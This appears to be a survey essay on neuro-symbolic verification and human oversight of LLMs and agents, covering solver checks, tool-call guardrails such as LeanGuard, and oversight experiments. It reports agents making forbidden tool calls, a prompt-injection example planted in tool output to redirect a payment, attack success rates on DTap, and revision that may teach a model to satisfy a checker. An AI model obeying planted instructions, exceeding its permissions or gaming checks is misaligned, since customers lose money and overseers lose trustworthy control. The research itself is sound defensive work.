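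*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a tool that checks whether a text follows its instructions. A language model breaks the instructions into separate requirements. It writes a small program to check each exact requirement, such as a word count, and judges vaguer ones, such as tone, itself. A solver then combines the results. On 820 test items with GPT-4.1, NSVIF wrongly approved 23. Su and colleagues trace all 23 errors to the model altering the text as it passed it to the checking program, which then approved the altered version because it met the requirements. Using ordinary code to copy the original text would avoid this.

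*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) checks a model's translation of a sentence into logic by having the model translate the result back into English and then into logic again. A solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, at least one of the translations was wrong, but they can also match when the same mistake persists through every step.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of an English sentence into logic without asking a language model for the verdict. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of the sentence, and a program converts them into logic. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings. If the program can't analyse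 the sentence fully, FOL-Proof usually abstains.

Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences with formulas and put one deliberate error in half of the formulas. FOL-Proof classified every formula correctly. The best language model judge accepted nearly all the correct formulas but also half the faulty ones, though it was a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Their version of the round-trip check accepted under 1 per cent of the correct formulas.

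In another test, a reasoning program could answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it. All the answers it gave were right, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions on three benchmarks. The benchmarks are artificial puzzles in simple English, and each benchmark needed its own settings. The logic has no arithmetic, so FOL-Proof could not check the park's prices.

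The component's few false approvals relied on readings that the grammar allows but people wouldn't normally intend. For example, it could accept "Some items are not refundable" as meaning "no items are refundable". Certification shows that a sentence can have a certain meaning, but not that the writer meant it, which is what the shop needs to know.

### Checking reasoning steps and reports

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2026) uses a solver to check a language model's written reasoning. In the paper's example, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. One step in the model's reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from the stated facts alone, so a language model supplies the missing premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver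 then confirms that the step follows. The reader receives a list of the premises, each marked as coming from the question, the source document or common sense, and can reject any she doesn't believe.

A step may fail because it contradicts what came before, because no premise supports it, or because the model can't translate it. Given the premise that Charlie is at most 18, the step "Charlie is at most 15" would be unsupported but not contradictory, since both could be true. Feng and colleagues mistakenly say it would contradict the premise.

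The VeriCoT paper reports tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The model was also allowed to revise reasoning that had failed.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct overall | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Answers correct where reasoning passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
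| Reasoning that passed after revision | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| Answers correct overall after revision | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

A pass is a strong sign of a correct answer on the puzzles, where the text contains everything relevant, but it raises the chance of a correct answer by only about three percentage points on the biomedical questions. After revision, far more of the reasoning passed, but the number of correct answers hardly changed. This makes it more likely that revision partly teaches a model to write what the checker accepts. A pass also depends on the premises. A language model that reviewed the common-sense premises judged 84 to 93 per cent of them acceptable, depending on the dataset. Even a flawless proof of the written steps doesn't show that the model used them to reach its answer.

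Much professional writing can't be expressed in logic, so *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) uses different checks for different kinds of content in HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes, rules check that the input is sufficient. One rule accepts either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. After the model has written a section, pattern matching compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the source, and treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For free text, the system compares sentences by similarity of meaning and wording.

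| What the system checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The exact checks did better but still missed 17 per cent of the invented values, because they can compare only values that fit their patterns. Sigloch and Benzmüller included correct statements in the tests but don't report how often the system raised a false alarm, so the detection rates are hard to judge. In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. With HAIMEDA, total working time fell by 30 per cent but the final review took twice as long, so some of the effort had evidently moved from writing to checking.

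### Valid statements that mislead

Suppose the refund rules entitle a customer to 240 euros, and the chatbot tells her she will get "240 or 300 euros". The statement follows from the rules, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A solver will therefore mark it as valid, but the customer will think she may get 300 euros.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this kind of failure is systematic. People draw conclusions from ordinary language that formal logic doesn't license, and a checker built on formal logic does not account for them. In one of their examples, tariffs for France will go up by 10 per cent. It follows logically that they will go up if interest rates do not decrease, but most readers would infer from this second statement that a fall in interest rates would prevent the rise.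 Similarly, if the chatbot wrote "if you still have the box, you will get 240 euros", a customer who had thrown the box away might never ask for her money.

Chan and colleagues argue that showing people the proof would not help much, because many users wouldn't read it and the proof is correct, so the misleading part is not in it. They propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists what readers would probably infer from a statement, and the solver checks each inference. The statement's score is the share of these inferences that the solver can prove. For "240 or 300 euros", the list would include "I may get 300 euros", which the rules contradict.

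They have not tested the idea, and one of their arguments counts against it. They reject combining logic with an additional test because people often draw acceptable inferences that can't be proved. For example, people infer from "the central bank may raise rates" that it might not raise them. Claim expansion would lower that harmless sentence's score for the same reason. An organization could still have someone check the wording when the score is low, as long as it doesn't treat the score as a final judgment.

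### Whether better language models make the check unnecessary

The main comparisons above used models from 2024 and 2025. Models from late 2026 are far stronger and would very probably get the park's prices right. Since the judge with extended thinking already approved many more good answers at a similar error rate, a current model might well beat the published results of Automated Reasoning checks on accuracy alone.

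Better models also improve symbolic checkers, because they translate more accurately. A checker needs a fairly capable model to be worth using. Su and colleagues found that with GPT-4.1, NSVIF wrongly approved 23 answers, compared with 347 for a simple language model judge and 117 for a more elaborate judge in which several roles debated the verdict. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than the simple judge. GPT-4o-mini misclassified requirements in 508 of the 820 items, for instance by writing a keyword search to decide whether a text was about education.

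Part of NSVIF's advantage came from tasks such as counting words, where GPT-4.1 tended to estimate. A current model can write and run a counting program on its own. This is a symbolic check in the broad sense, but the model writes it for the task at hand and nobody reviews it in advance.

Interacting rules remain difficult for models without such help. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five specialised guard models on applying a written safety policy to conversations. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts. Checking the rules one at a time improved the results. A solver can handle dependencies between rules once it has the right formulas, so a symbolic component is most likely to keep an advantage in accuracy on such rules.

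If a judge eventually makes fewer mistakes than any solver-based checker, it will be the better choice for a company that cares only about correct answers. A company that has to justify individual decisions to an auditor may still prefer readable rules and a solver that always gives the same verdict on the same formulas. The translation of answers into formulas can vary, so that company would also need to compare a sample of formulas with the sentences they came from.

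## Benchmark tests of components that plan or restrict an agent's actions

Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with an agent, a language model that decides which tools to call and in what order. The agent talks to customers, looks up their orders and sends refunds. The shop can correct a wrong answer in its next message, but it may never recover a refund sent to the wrong account. Designers can use rules to restrict the agent's tool calls, or have a symbolic component make the plan and a neural network only carry it out.

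### Rules between an agent and its tools

Agents often receive their rules only as written instructions. In τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, an airline agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, because only a written instruction forbids it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary code should enforce such rules. Most of their symbolic guardrails are simple checks on a tool call. For example, before the agent cancels a ticket, the code compares the ticket's owner with the customer's number. Other guardrails make the customer confirm an action herself, or block every other tool until she has logged in.

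Hong and colleagues went through the policies of three benchmarks to count the written requirements that code could enforce. Two of the benchmarks came with a policy. MedAgentBench did not, so language models wrote one, and no medical expert reviewed it.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
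| MedAgentBench | medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93. The other five, all medical, need rules about the order of calls or where information may flow.

The 74 per cent figure applies only where requirements are precise enough to check, which is rare. Of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, 49 state no requirements. Another 19 state only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven contain rules that can be verified. When "unsafe" is left undefined, neither an engineer nor an overseer can say for certain whether the agent broke the rule.

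Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full policy in their instructions in both cases.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
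| MedAgentBench, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With guardrails, the violation rate is zero in every row. This result was guaranteed, because the guardrails define what counts as a violation and reject every call that commits one. Buyers can use the tests to see how much of the policy the rules cover and whether the agent still gets its work done.

In the medical test, Hong and colleagues wrote guardrails for 23 of the 57 requirements, and the benchmark already enforced one more. Ten of the other 33 were enforceable in principle but needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each medicine. The agent could have broken any of those 33 requirements and still scored zero violations.

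Agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every comparison, although the gains on τ²-Bench could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the error message identifies the broken rule, and the agent then tries a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong result.

The violation rates without guardrails should be read with more caution, because they include calls where the agent couldn't supply the information needed for a check, even if the call would have done no harm. Both models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 alone cut violations on τ²-Bench from 52 to 20 per cent. A company that can't accept a single wrong payment may still want to enforce the rule in code.

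Some of these checks offer only a limited guarantee because the agent itself enters the customer number used to check ownership. If a caller persuades the agent to enter the real owner's number, the check passes unless another rule ties that number to the person who logged in.

### Requirements that resist rules

Hong and colleagues found no way to enforce 33 of the 126 requirements, and they describe four recurring kinds:

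- **Tone.** A medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement.
- **Invention.** The airline agent must not give information that neither the customer nor a tool has provided.
- **Procedure.** The agent must ask for the customer's details before it asks about the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

The last one is less precise than it looks, because somebody has to decide whether a customer has asked when she writes, "I missed my sister's wedding because of you, what are you going to do about it?" The guard in GRACE has the same difficulty in classifying whether an action counts as reporting a risk.

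Engineers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then the customer who missed the wedding can't get compensation until she types that word. Hong and colleagues also suggest splitting a booking among several agents that work in sequence, which would enforce the order of the questions but require a redesign.

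For the remaining requirements, they recommend language model judges, which can catch some invented statements but guarantee nothing. The people responsible for the policy should choose between a crude rule and a fallible judge, because that choice determines which customers the system will treat wrongly. Where single cases are expensive, a person can judge each one, as the approver does with refunds above 200 euros.

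### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) presents a shield that blocks an agent's tool calls when they break set rules, and proves in Lean that the shield's decision procedure is correct. In the main example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output to charge the price difference to a gift card. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on her account. It checks its rules against the shop's database and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy a rule just by stating that the customer agreed.

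A call goes through only if a permit covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no necessary data are missing. Rules can refer to the past. One requires the agent to read an order's status before changing the order, and another allows only one exchange per order, even if the agent retries because the first attempt seemed to fail.

The proof shows that the program allows a call exactly when the formal meaning of the policy does, for every policy in LeanGuard's language and every history of calls. Lean checks the proof when engineers build the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

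As with other shields, LeanGuard's guarantee assumes that the specification and incoming data are correct. The three τ²-Bench policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, which a language model helped draft and people corrected. The guarantee also assumes that every call that matters passes through LeanGuard and that the record of the customer's consent is correct. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and one of its mistakes was to omit the customer's payment limit from an approval.

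The proof therefore rules out only a bug in the checker. This helps little with a comparison of two customer numbers, which anyone can inspect, and more with rules about long histories, where programmers easily make mistakes.

#### What it blocked

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-Bench tasks. Without a guard, the agents carried out a total of at least 33 forbidden calls across 28 of the 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which its design again guarantees.

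Sankar and colleagues' figure of two per cent of runs is far below the 20 and 52 per cent Hong and colleagues found on the airline tasks of the same benchmark. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in counting. Sankar and colleagues count only calls that ran and changed data, and they could not check afterwards whether a customer had consented. Missing confirmation was one of the most common reasons for a refusal when LeanGuard was on.

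Agents completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks without a guard and 68.9 per cent when LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason. When LeanGuard named the failed rule and added a hint, they completed 70.9 per cent. The difference between this result and that of the unguarded agents could be due to chance. With the named rule and hint, completion of the retail tasks fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent, but small gains in the airline and telecom tasks partly offset this fall in the average.

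A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can take control of an agent. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The agents had permission only to read data, so they could not book trips or place trades. On telecom tasks, which rarely require changes to data, the agents' success rate stayed at 75 per cent, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The test doesn't show how well a policy that permits legitimate changes would resist attack.

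LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, and in 158 of them it allowed no call at all. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a manipulated diagnosis or a request for card details under a false pretext. Rules on tool calls can't block harmful text, so a person or another component has to check it.

#### What agents did after a refusal

When a refusal gave no reason, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5 per cent). When it named the failed rule and included a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1 per cent). Agents also repeated blocked calls less often with this feedback. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without feedback, and 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions with it.

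These rates are low partly because many of the refused actions should never have been carried out. Of 1,613 refusals under the policy, 191 were for actions the agent had already taken and 153 were for actions it was not allowed to take. In another 534, the agent had tried to use a tool outside its interface, usually one on the customer's phone. Even so, small models seem to benefit from an explained refusal less often than Hong and colleagues' account would suggest.

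Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. In a replay after the tests, it found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. Another 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The customer may have wanted to use up her certificate, so she should see the new version before it runs.

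The most useful result for overseers comes from an audit in which a language model judged the conversations and flagged 88 runs where LeanGuard had allowed every call. In some cases the judge was right because the Lean policy lacked a rule, such as one against transferring customers to a human agent too early. In others it objected to switching on roaming because it couldn't see the system's data showing that the phone was abroad. A person who reviews only transcripts could make the same mistake. LeanGuard's log contains the missing facts and the rules that failed, but Sankar and colleagues did not test whether people can use it.

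### Planners that direct a robot

With a guardrail, the neural network still makes the plan. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, Tufts University, 2026) tested a system in which a symbolic component makes the plan instead. It compared this system with π0, a vision-language-action model, meaning a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

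The task was a simulated Tower of Hanoi, in which a robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. In the neuro-symbolic system, an object detector locates the blocks, a classical planner works out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each move. The system derived its planning rules from 50 human-labeled demonstrations of single stacking moves and had no demonstrations of the whole puzzle being solved. The researchers trained π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which showed complete three-block solutions.

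The neuro-symbolic system solved the three-block puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for the better of two versions of π0. Neither system had been trained on the full four-block puzzle. The neuro-symbolic system solved it in 78 per cent of attempts, while both versions of π0 failed every time.

The neuro-symbolic system's object detector and specialised movement networks, as well as its planner, must account for part of these results. One version of π0 received correct commands from an external planner, one move at a time, and still failed, so much of its difficulty was in carrying out the moves. Three blocks take 7 moves and four blocks take 15. If each move succeeds independently, a 34 per cent success rate on three blocks implies about 86 per cent per move, which gives only 10 per cent on four blocks. The neuro-symbolic system's 95 per cent implies more than 99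 per cent per move.

Fine-tuning π0, a general model, for the Tower of Hanoi took nearly a hundred times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that π0 took more than a day and a half to train and the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes. However, the neuro-symbolic system was built for this kind of puzzle, and the Tower of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and exact. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, welcomes the study as support for the hybrid systems he has long advocated, but he also points out that this one is purpose-built.

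Tests on other tasks gave similar results, with smaller energy savings. In *SkipVLA* (2026), a classical planner takes over some of the steps from newer robot models on real hardware. Across three pick-and-place tasks, this reduced the energy used per successful trial by an average of 52.4 per cent with one model and 29.1 per cent with another, not counting the energy used in training. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision model supplies only the facts that a household task requires and a planner does the rest. This system completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of tasks in one simulated home and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in another set of simulated tasks. Small models with the planner did better than much larger ones without it.

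None of these results measures oversight, and Duggan and colleagues did not ask anyone to read a plan. The Tufts design does make oversight possible, because the complete list of moves exists before the arm starts, and a reviewer could reject a move that puts a large block on a small one. The reviewer could also check the planning rules, which matters because the system inferred them from examples and might have missed a rule. Neither the list nor the rules would show that the gripper is about to drop a block.

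### Programs learned from a computer-use agent

Many office tasks, such as filing an expense report, recur with small changes. A computer-use agent, which operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking, normally works out every step from scratch. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn the agent's exploration into a program that the computer can rerun.

One task is to give every slide in a presentation a blue background. The agent tried to select all the slides, but only the first one turned blue. A language model converted the agent's attempt into a program. Two other models judged the result, one by inspecting the files and the other by comparing successive screens. The agent then continued from the point of failure, and a coding model rewrote the program using the results. After two rounds, the program changed the colour directly in the presentation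 file and reloaded it. Ordinary code fixes the order of steps, while a neural network still finds buttons on the screen and answers questions such as whether a menu shows "Reload".

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single run, averaged over three runs, and the percentage solved in all three.

| Benchmark | Model | Agent, single run | Agent, all three | Program, single run | Program, all three |
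|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ScienceBoard | Claude Opus 5 | 38.7 | 29.6 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 72.0 |

On OSWorld, the programs were slightly less likely than the agent to succeed in a single run but much more consistent. They were also 15 to 217 times cheaper to run. With GPT-5.6 Terra on ScienceBoard, building a program cost 2.03 dollars on average. Each run then cost about half a cent, compared with 8 cents for the agent, so a program recovered its building cost after 27 runs. In the most favourable setting, this took about three runs.

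Programs also worked on some versions of tasks that were not used to build them. They solved 55 per cent of 40 tasks in all three runs when details such as dates or file names had changed, and 60 per cent of 35 tasks when the computer started in a different state. On much longer tasks, they fully solved 16.8 per cent in all three runs, compared with 22.4 per cent for the agent.

Consistency helps an overseer because a program that fails the same way every time is easier to catch in testing than an agent that fails one time in five. An overseer can also read a program before it runs. This is realistic for the slide programs, but the programs for the longest tasks averaged 970 lines. Some of the changes that make programs dependable also make them harder to monitor. The final slide program edits the file directly, so someone watching the screen sees no changes until the slides reload.

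The automatic judges are not reliable enough to replace a human reviewer. Depending on the benchmark and model, 23 to 58 per cent of the programs they accepted failed at least one of three test runs. In a small check against human labels, the judge that compares screens found the faulty step in nine of the ten cases where the fault was visible, but in none of the six where it wasn't.

Suh and colleagues add a last check before each action that changes something. A vision model approves or rejects the action, and the system can ask a person if the model rejects it. In a test with unexpected changes to the computer's starting state, one model let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have stopped. A stricter model let through six, but it interrupted between 9 and 25 per cent of correct runs, depending on the setting. Hong and colleagues' guardrails can't miss a violation of an encoded rule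 as these models can miss a bad action, but nobody had written rules for these unexpected changes.

### Rules extracted from a trained policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network, which people can't read. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) presents a network that engineers can convert into logical rules after training.

The nodes in its first layer behave like "and", and those in its second layer behave like "or". Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. For an "and" node, the bias is the largest weight minus the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. With two inputs weighted 6, the bias is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the node outputs 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. If one is false, it outputs 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which counts as false. An "or" node's bias has the opposite sign,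 so one true input is enough.

During training the weights can take any value, and the nodes only roughly follow logic. Extraction has four steps:

1. Remove connections that make little or no difference to the policy.
2. Round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6.
3. Remove any connections that have become unnecessary.
4. Write each node as a rule.

If the policy must choose randomly between actions, the second layer keeps its weights and the rules include probabilities. In one test, an agent walked along a corridor where one position reversed the controls. Its whole policy became two rules: go left in position 1 and right everywhere else.

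#### How closely the rules match the network

The weak point is rounding the weights, which can change the recommended actions. In one failed case, an action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. The second condition was true, but the third was false and outweighed it, so the network rejected the action. After rounding, all three weights were 6, so one true condition was enough to recommend the action. As a result, the rules recommended two actions at once.

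How often this matters varies by task. In a corridor with three doors, 26 of 32 training runs produced a network that reached the end, and 25 of those 26 gave rules that worked perfectly. In blackjack, the network's preferred move differed from a reference strategy in about 21 per cent of situations and the rules' in about 28 per cent, so the network and the rules must have disagreed in at least 7 per cent. The share of games won fell from 42.2 per cent with the network to 40.8 per cent with the rules. In a taxi simulation, the rounded networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of 300 starting positions.

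An overseer can therefore use the blackjack rules to predict reliably what the system will do only if the rules replace the network, which makes the system play slightly worse.

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) presents a method that avoids rounding by learning explicit rules from the start. It creates many variants of a system, each with a new rule or different network weights, and keeps one of the best. Across 150 runs, the typical system reproduced a hidden set of rules almost perfectly. The method needed much more computation than an ordinary network of similar accuracy. It also only adds rules, and later rules override earlier ones, so a reader may have to work through some that no longer have any effect.

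#### Editing the rules

Baugh and colleagues also altered the corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking onto it. In a second version, the agent had to walk onto the goal and then operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed in both versions. The researchers edited a few lines of the extracted rules and converted them back into weights, and the new network finished both versions in the fewest possible steps without retraining. They prove that, for rounded weights, converting rules to weights or weights to rules preserves the rules' meaning.

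This is direct evidence that people can correct a learned policy through its rules, though the people who did so had designed the method and the corridor was tiny. A separate network, which the edits don't change, converts the agent's view into the conditions used in the rules, but these conditions have no meaningful names. Under one of the edited rules, the agent operates whatever is in front of it if a_1 and a_12 are true and a_3 is false. A solver can list combinations of grid squares that would define each condition, but the editor has to work out from them what a_12 means before she can safely change the rule.

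## Experiments on people who oversee systems with readable components

Researchers have to test people to find out whether the refund approver will notice the word "unopened" next to a message about headphones the customer has worn, because no proof or benchmark can show this. They also have to compare those people with others who are given less to read.

Few trials use a complete neuro-symbolic system. Most give people only a readable formula, a set of concepts or a specification, so each tests one part of an overseer's job.

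### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments, four studies with 3,800 people and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and essentially the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how much of the model people could see.

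People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with the formula hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds 350,000 dollars per bathroom and doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed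 from the prediction.

This probably happened because participants had too much to read. When they were told in a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Designers could easily copy both measures. For example, the refund assistant could prompt the approver to enter the headphones' condition before it shows her the language model's answer.

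### Correcting concepts

Papers on concept bottleneck models often report that "human intervention" raises accuracy, even though no human took part in the tests. The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies a picture from a caption. To simulate a person's correction, the researchers added the top concept of the picture's true class to each caption. On a set of flower pictures, accuracy on the twenty hardest classes rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent. An overseer who didn't already know the flower couldn't have chosen that concept. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), interventions on the whole test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raised accuracy from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. Such tests show that a model's decisions respond to good corrections, but they don't measure whether people would supply them.

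Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct a model's concept values themselves in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures of skin lesions. A model suggested whether each lesion was malignant and displayed its values for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change any value with a slider and watch the suggestion update. In a second trial, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card.

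The table gives the average percentage of correct moves in blackjack. Players without a model got 74.4 per cent right.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Move, concepts and sliders, but never used the sliders | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Move, concepts and sliders, and used the sliders | 83.8 | 84.3 |

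Players who saw the concepts did better than players who saw only the move (p = 0.042, on a one-tailed test for a difference in that direction only). The result would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level on the usual two-tailed test. Correcting the concepts brought no significant further gain. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders appeared to do better than those who didn't. But each group started with about 13 people, and they chose whether to use the sliders, so the more careful players may have been the ones who used them.

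The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0 per cent of the time. The model alone got 70 per cent of these pictures right. Furby and colleagues had no group of doctors working without the model, so the trial can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

People's changes generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, except with the accurate blackjack model, but the decisions mostly didn't improve. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the suggested diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changes altered the suggested move. The participants couldn't read how much weight the model had learned to give each concept, and nearly half of the doctors' changes were experiments to see how the model would react. The refund approver doesn't have to experiment, because she can read the rules. These trials tested readable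 concepts without readable rules, and people who had both might do better.

Players also showed signs of misplaced trust. They agreed with the model more often in games where they used the sliders (86.7 per cent of the time, against 77.1 per cent in other games), but did not play significantly better. Doctors agreed with the model's first suggestion less often when they used the sliders (65.6 per cent of cases, against 81.8 per cent of the others). Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy, but the doctors chose which cases to probe and may have probed the ones they already doubted.

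Two older trials that Furby and colleagues describe were more encouraging. In one, people corrected the concepts that a recommender system used to choose documents for them, and its accuracy rose by 20 to 47 per cent. In the other, people picked concepts for a model to drop after its data had changed, which worked nearly as well as retraining it. The recommender's users had an advantage over the doctors because each user knew best what she wanted to read.

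### Reading specifications and explanations

An experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), reported in *STL*, gives reason to doubt that people reading the water tank's four safety formulas would reliably notice that none mentions temperature. In the experiment, 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, judged sets of formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold and when. They had to decide whether each set would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. On average they judged 45 per cent of the sets correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the sets, which raised their score on valid specifications and lowered it on faulty ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were the most overconfident.

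Plain English might be easier to judge than formulas. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a simulated rescue robot's actions on 29 students. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate the robot's policy. It then takes the yes-or-no tests that lead to the robot's current action, and a language model turns them into ordinary prose. The explanation is post-hoc, because the robot doesn't use the tree. Participants predicted the robot's next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

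With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of being right to 80 per cent. The odds were 14.2 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the robot's behaviour, and 18.1 times as high as with the same chain of tests in template English. If these ratios can be compared, people predicted worse with the template version than with no explanation, so rules that are faithful and written in English may still be hard to understand.

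Participants also marked the statements they thought were false, but their marks weren't significantly related to which statements were actually false. False statements didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of their predictions, though with 29 people Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed an effect. Explanations that describe the wrong strategy seem more harmful. When the language model had only examples of behaviour, it tended to describe the robot as clearing rubble as soon as it found any. None of 20 such explanations identified the robot's strategy in ambiguous situations where it was exploring first. Participants still rated the example-based explanations about as helpful as the better ones. Some said in interviews that an explanation didn't fit this robot but could have been valid for another.

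*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also reported a gap between preference and performance. A new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but they showed only a limited preference for it over the older kind. Asking overseers which display they like is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they perform with each one.

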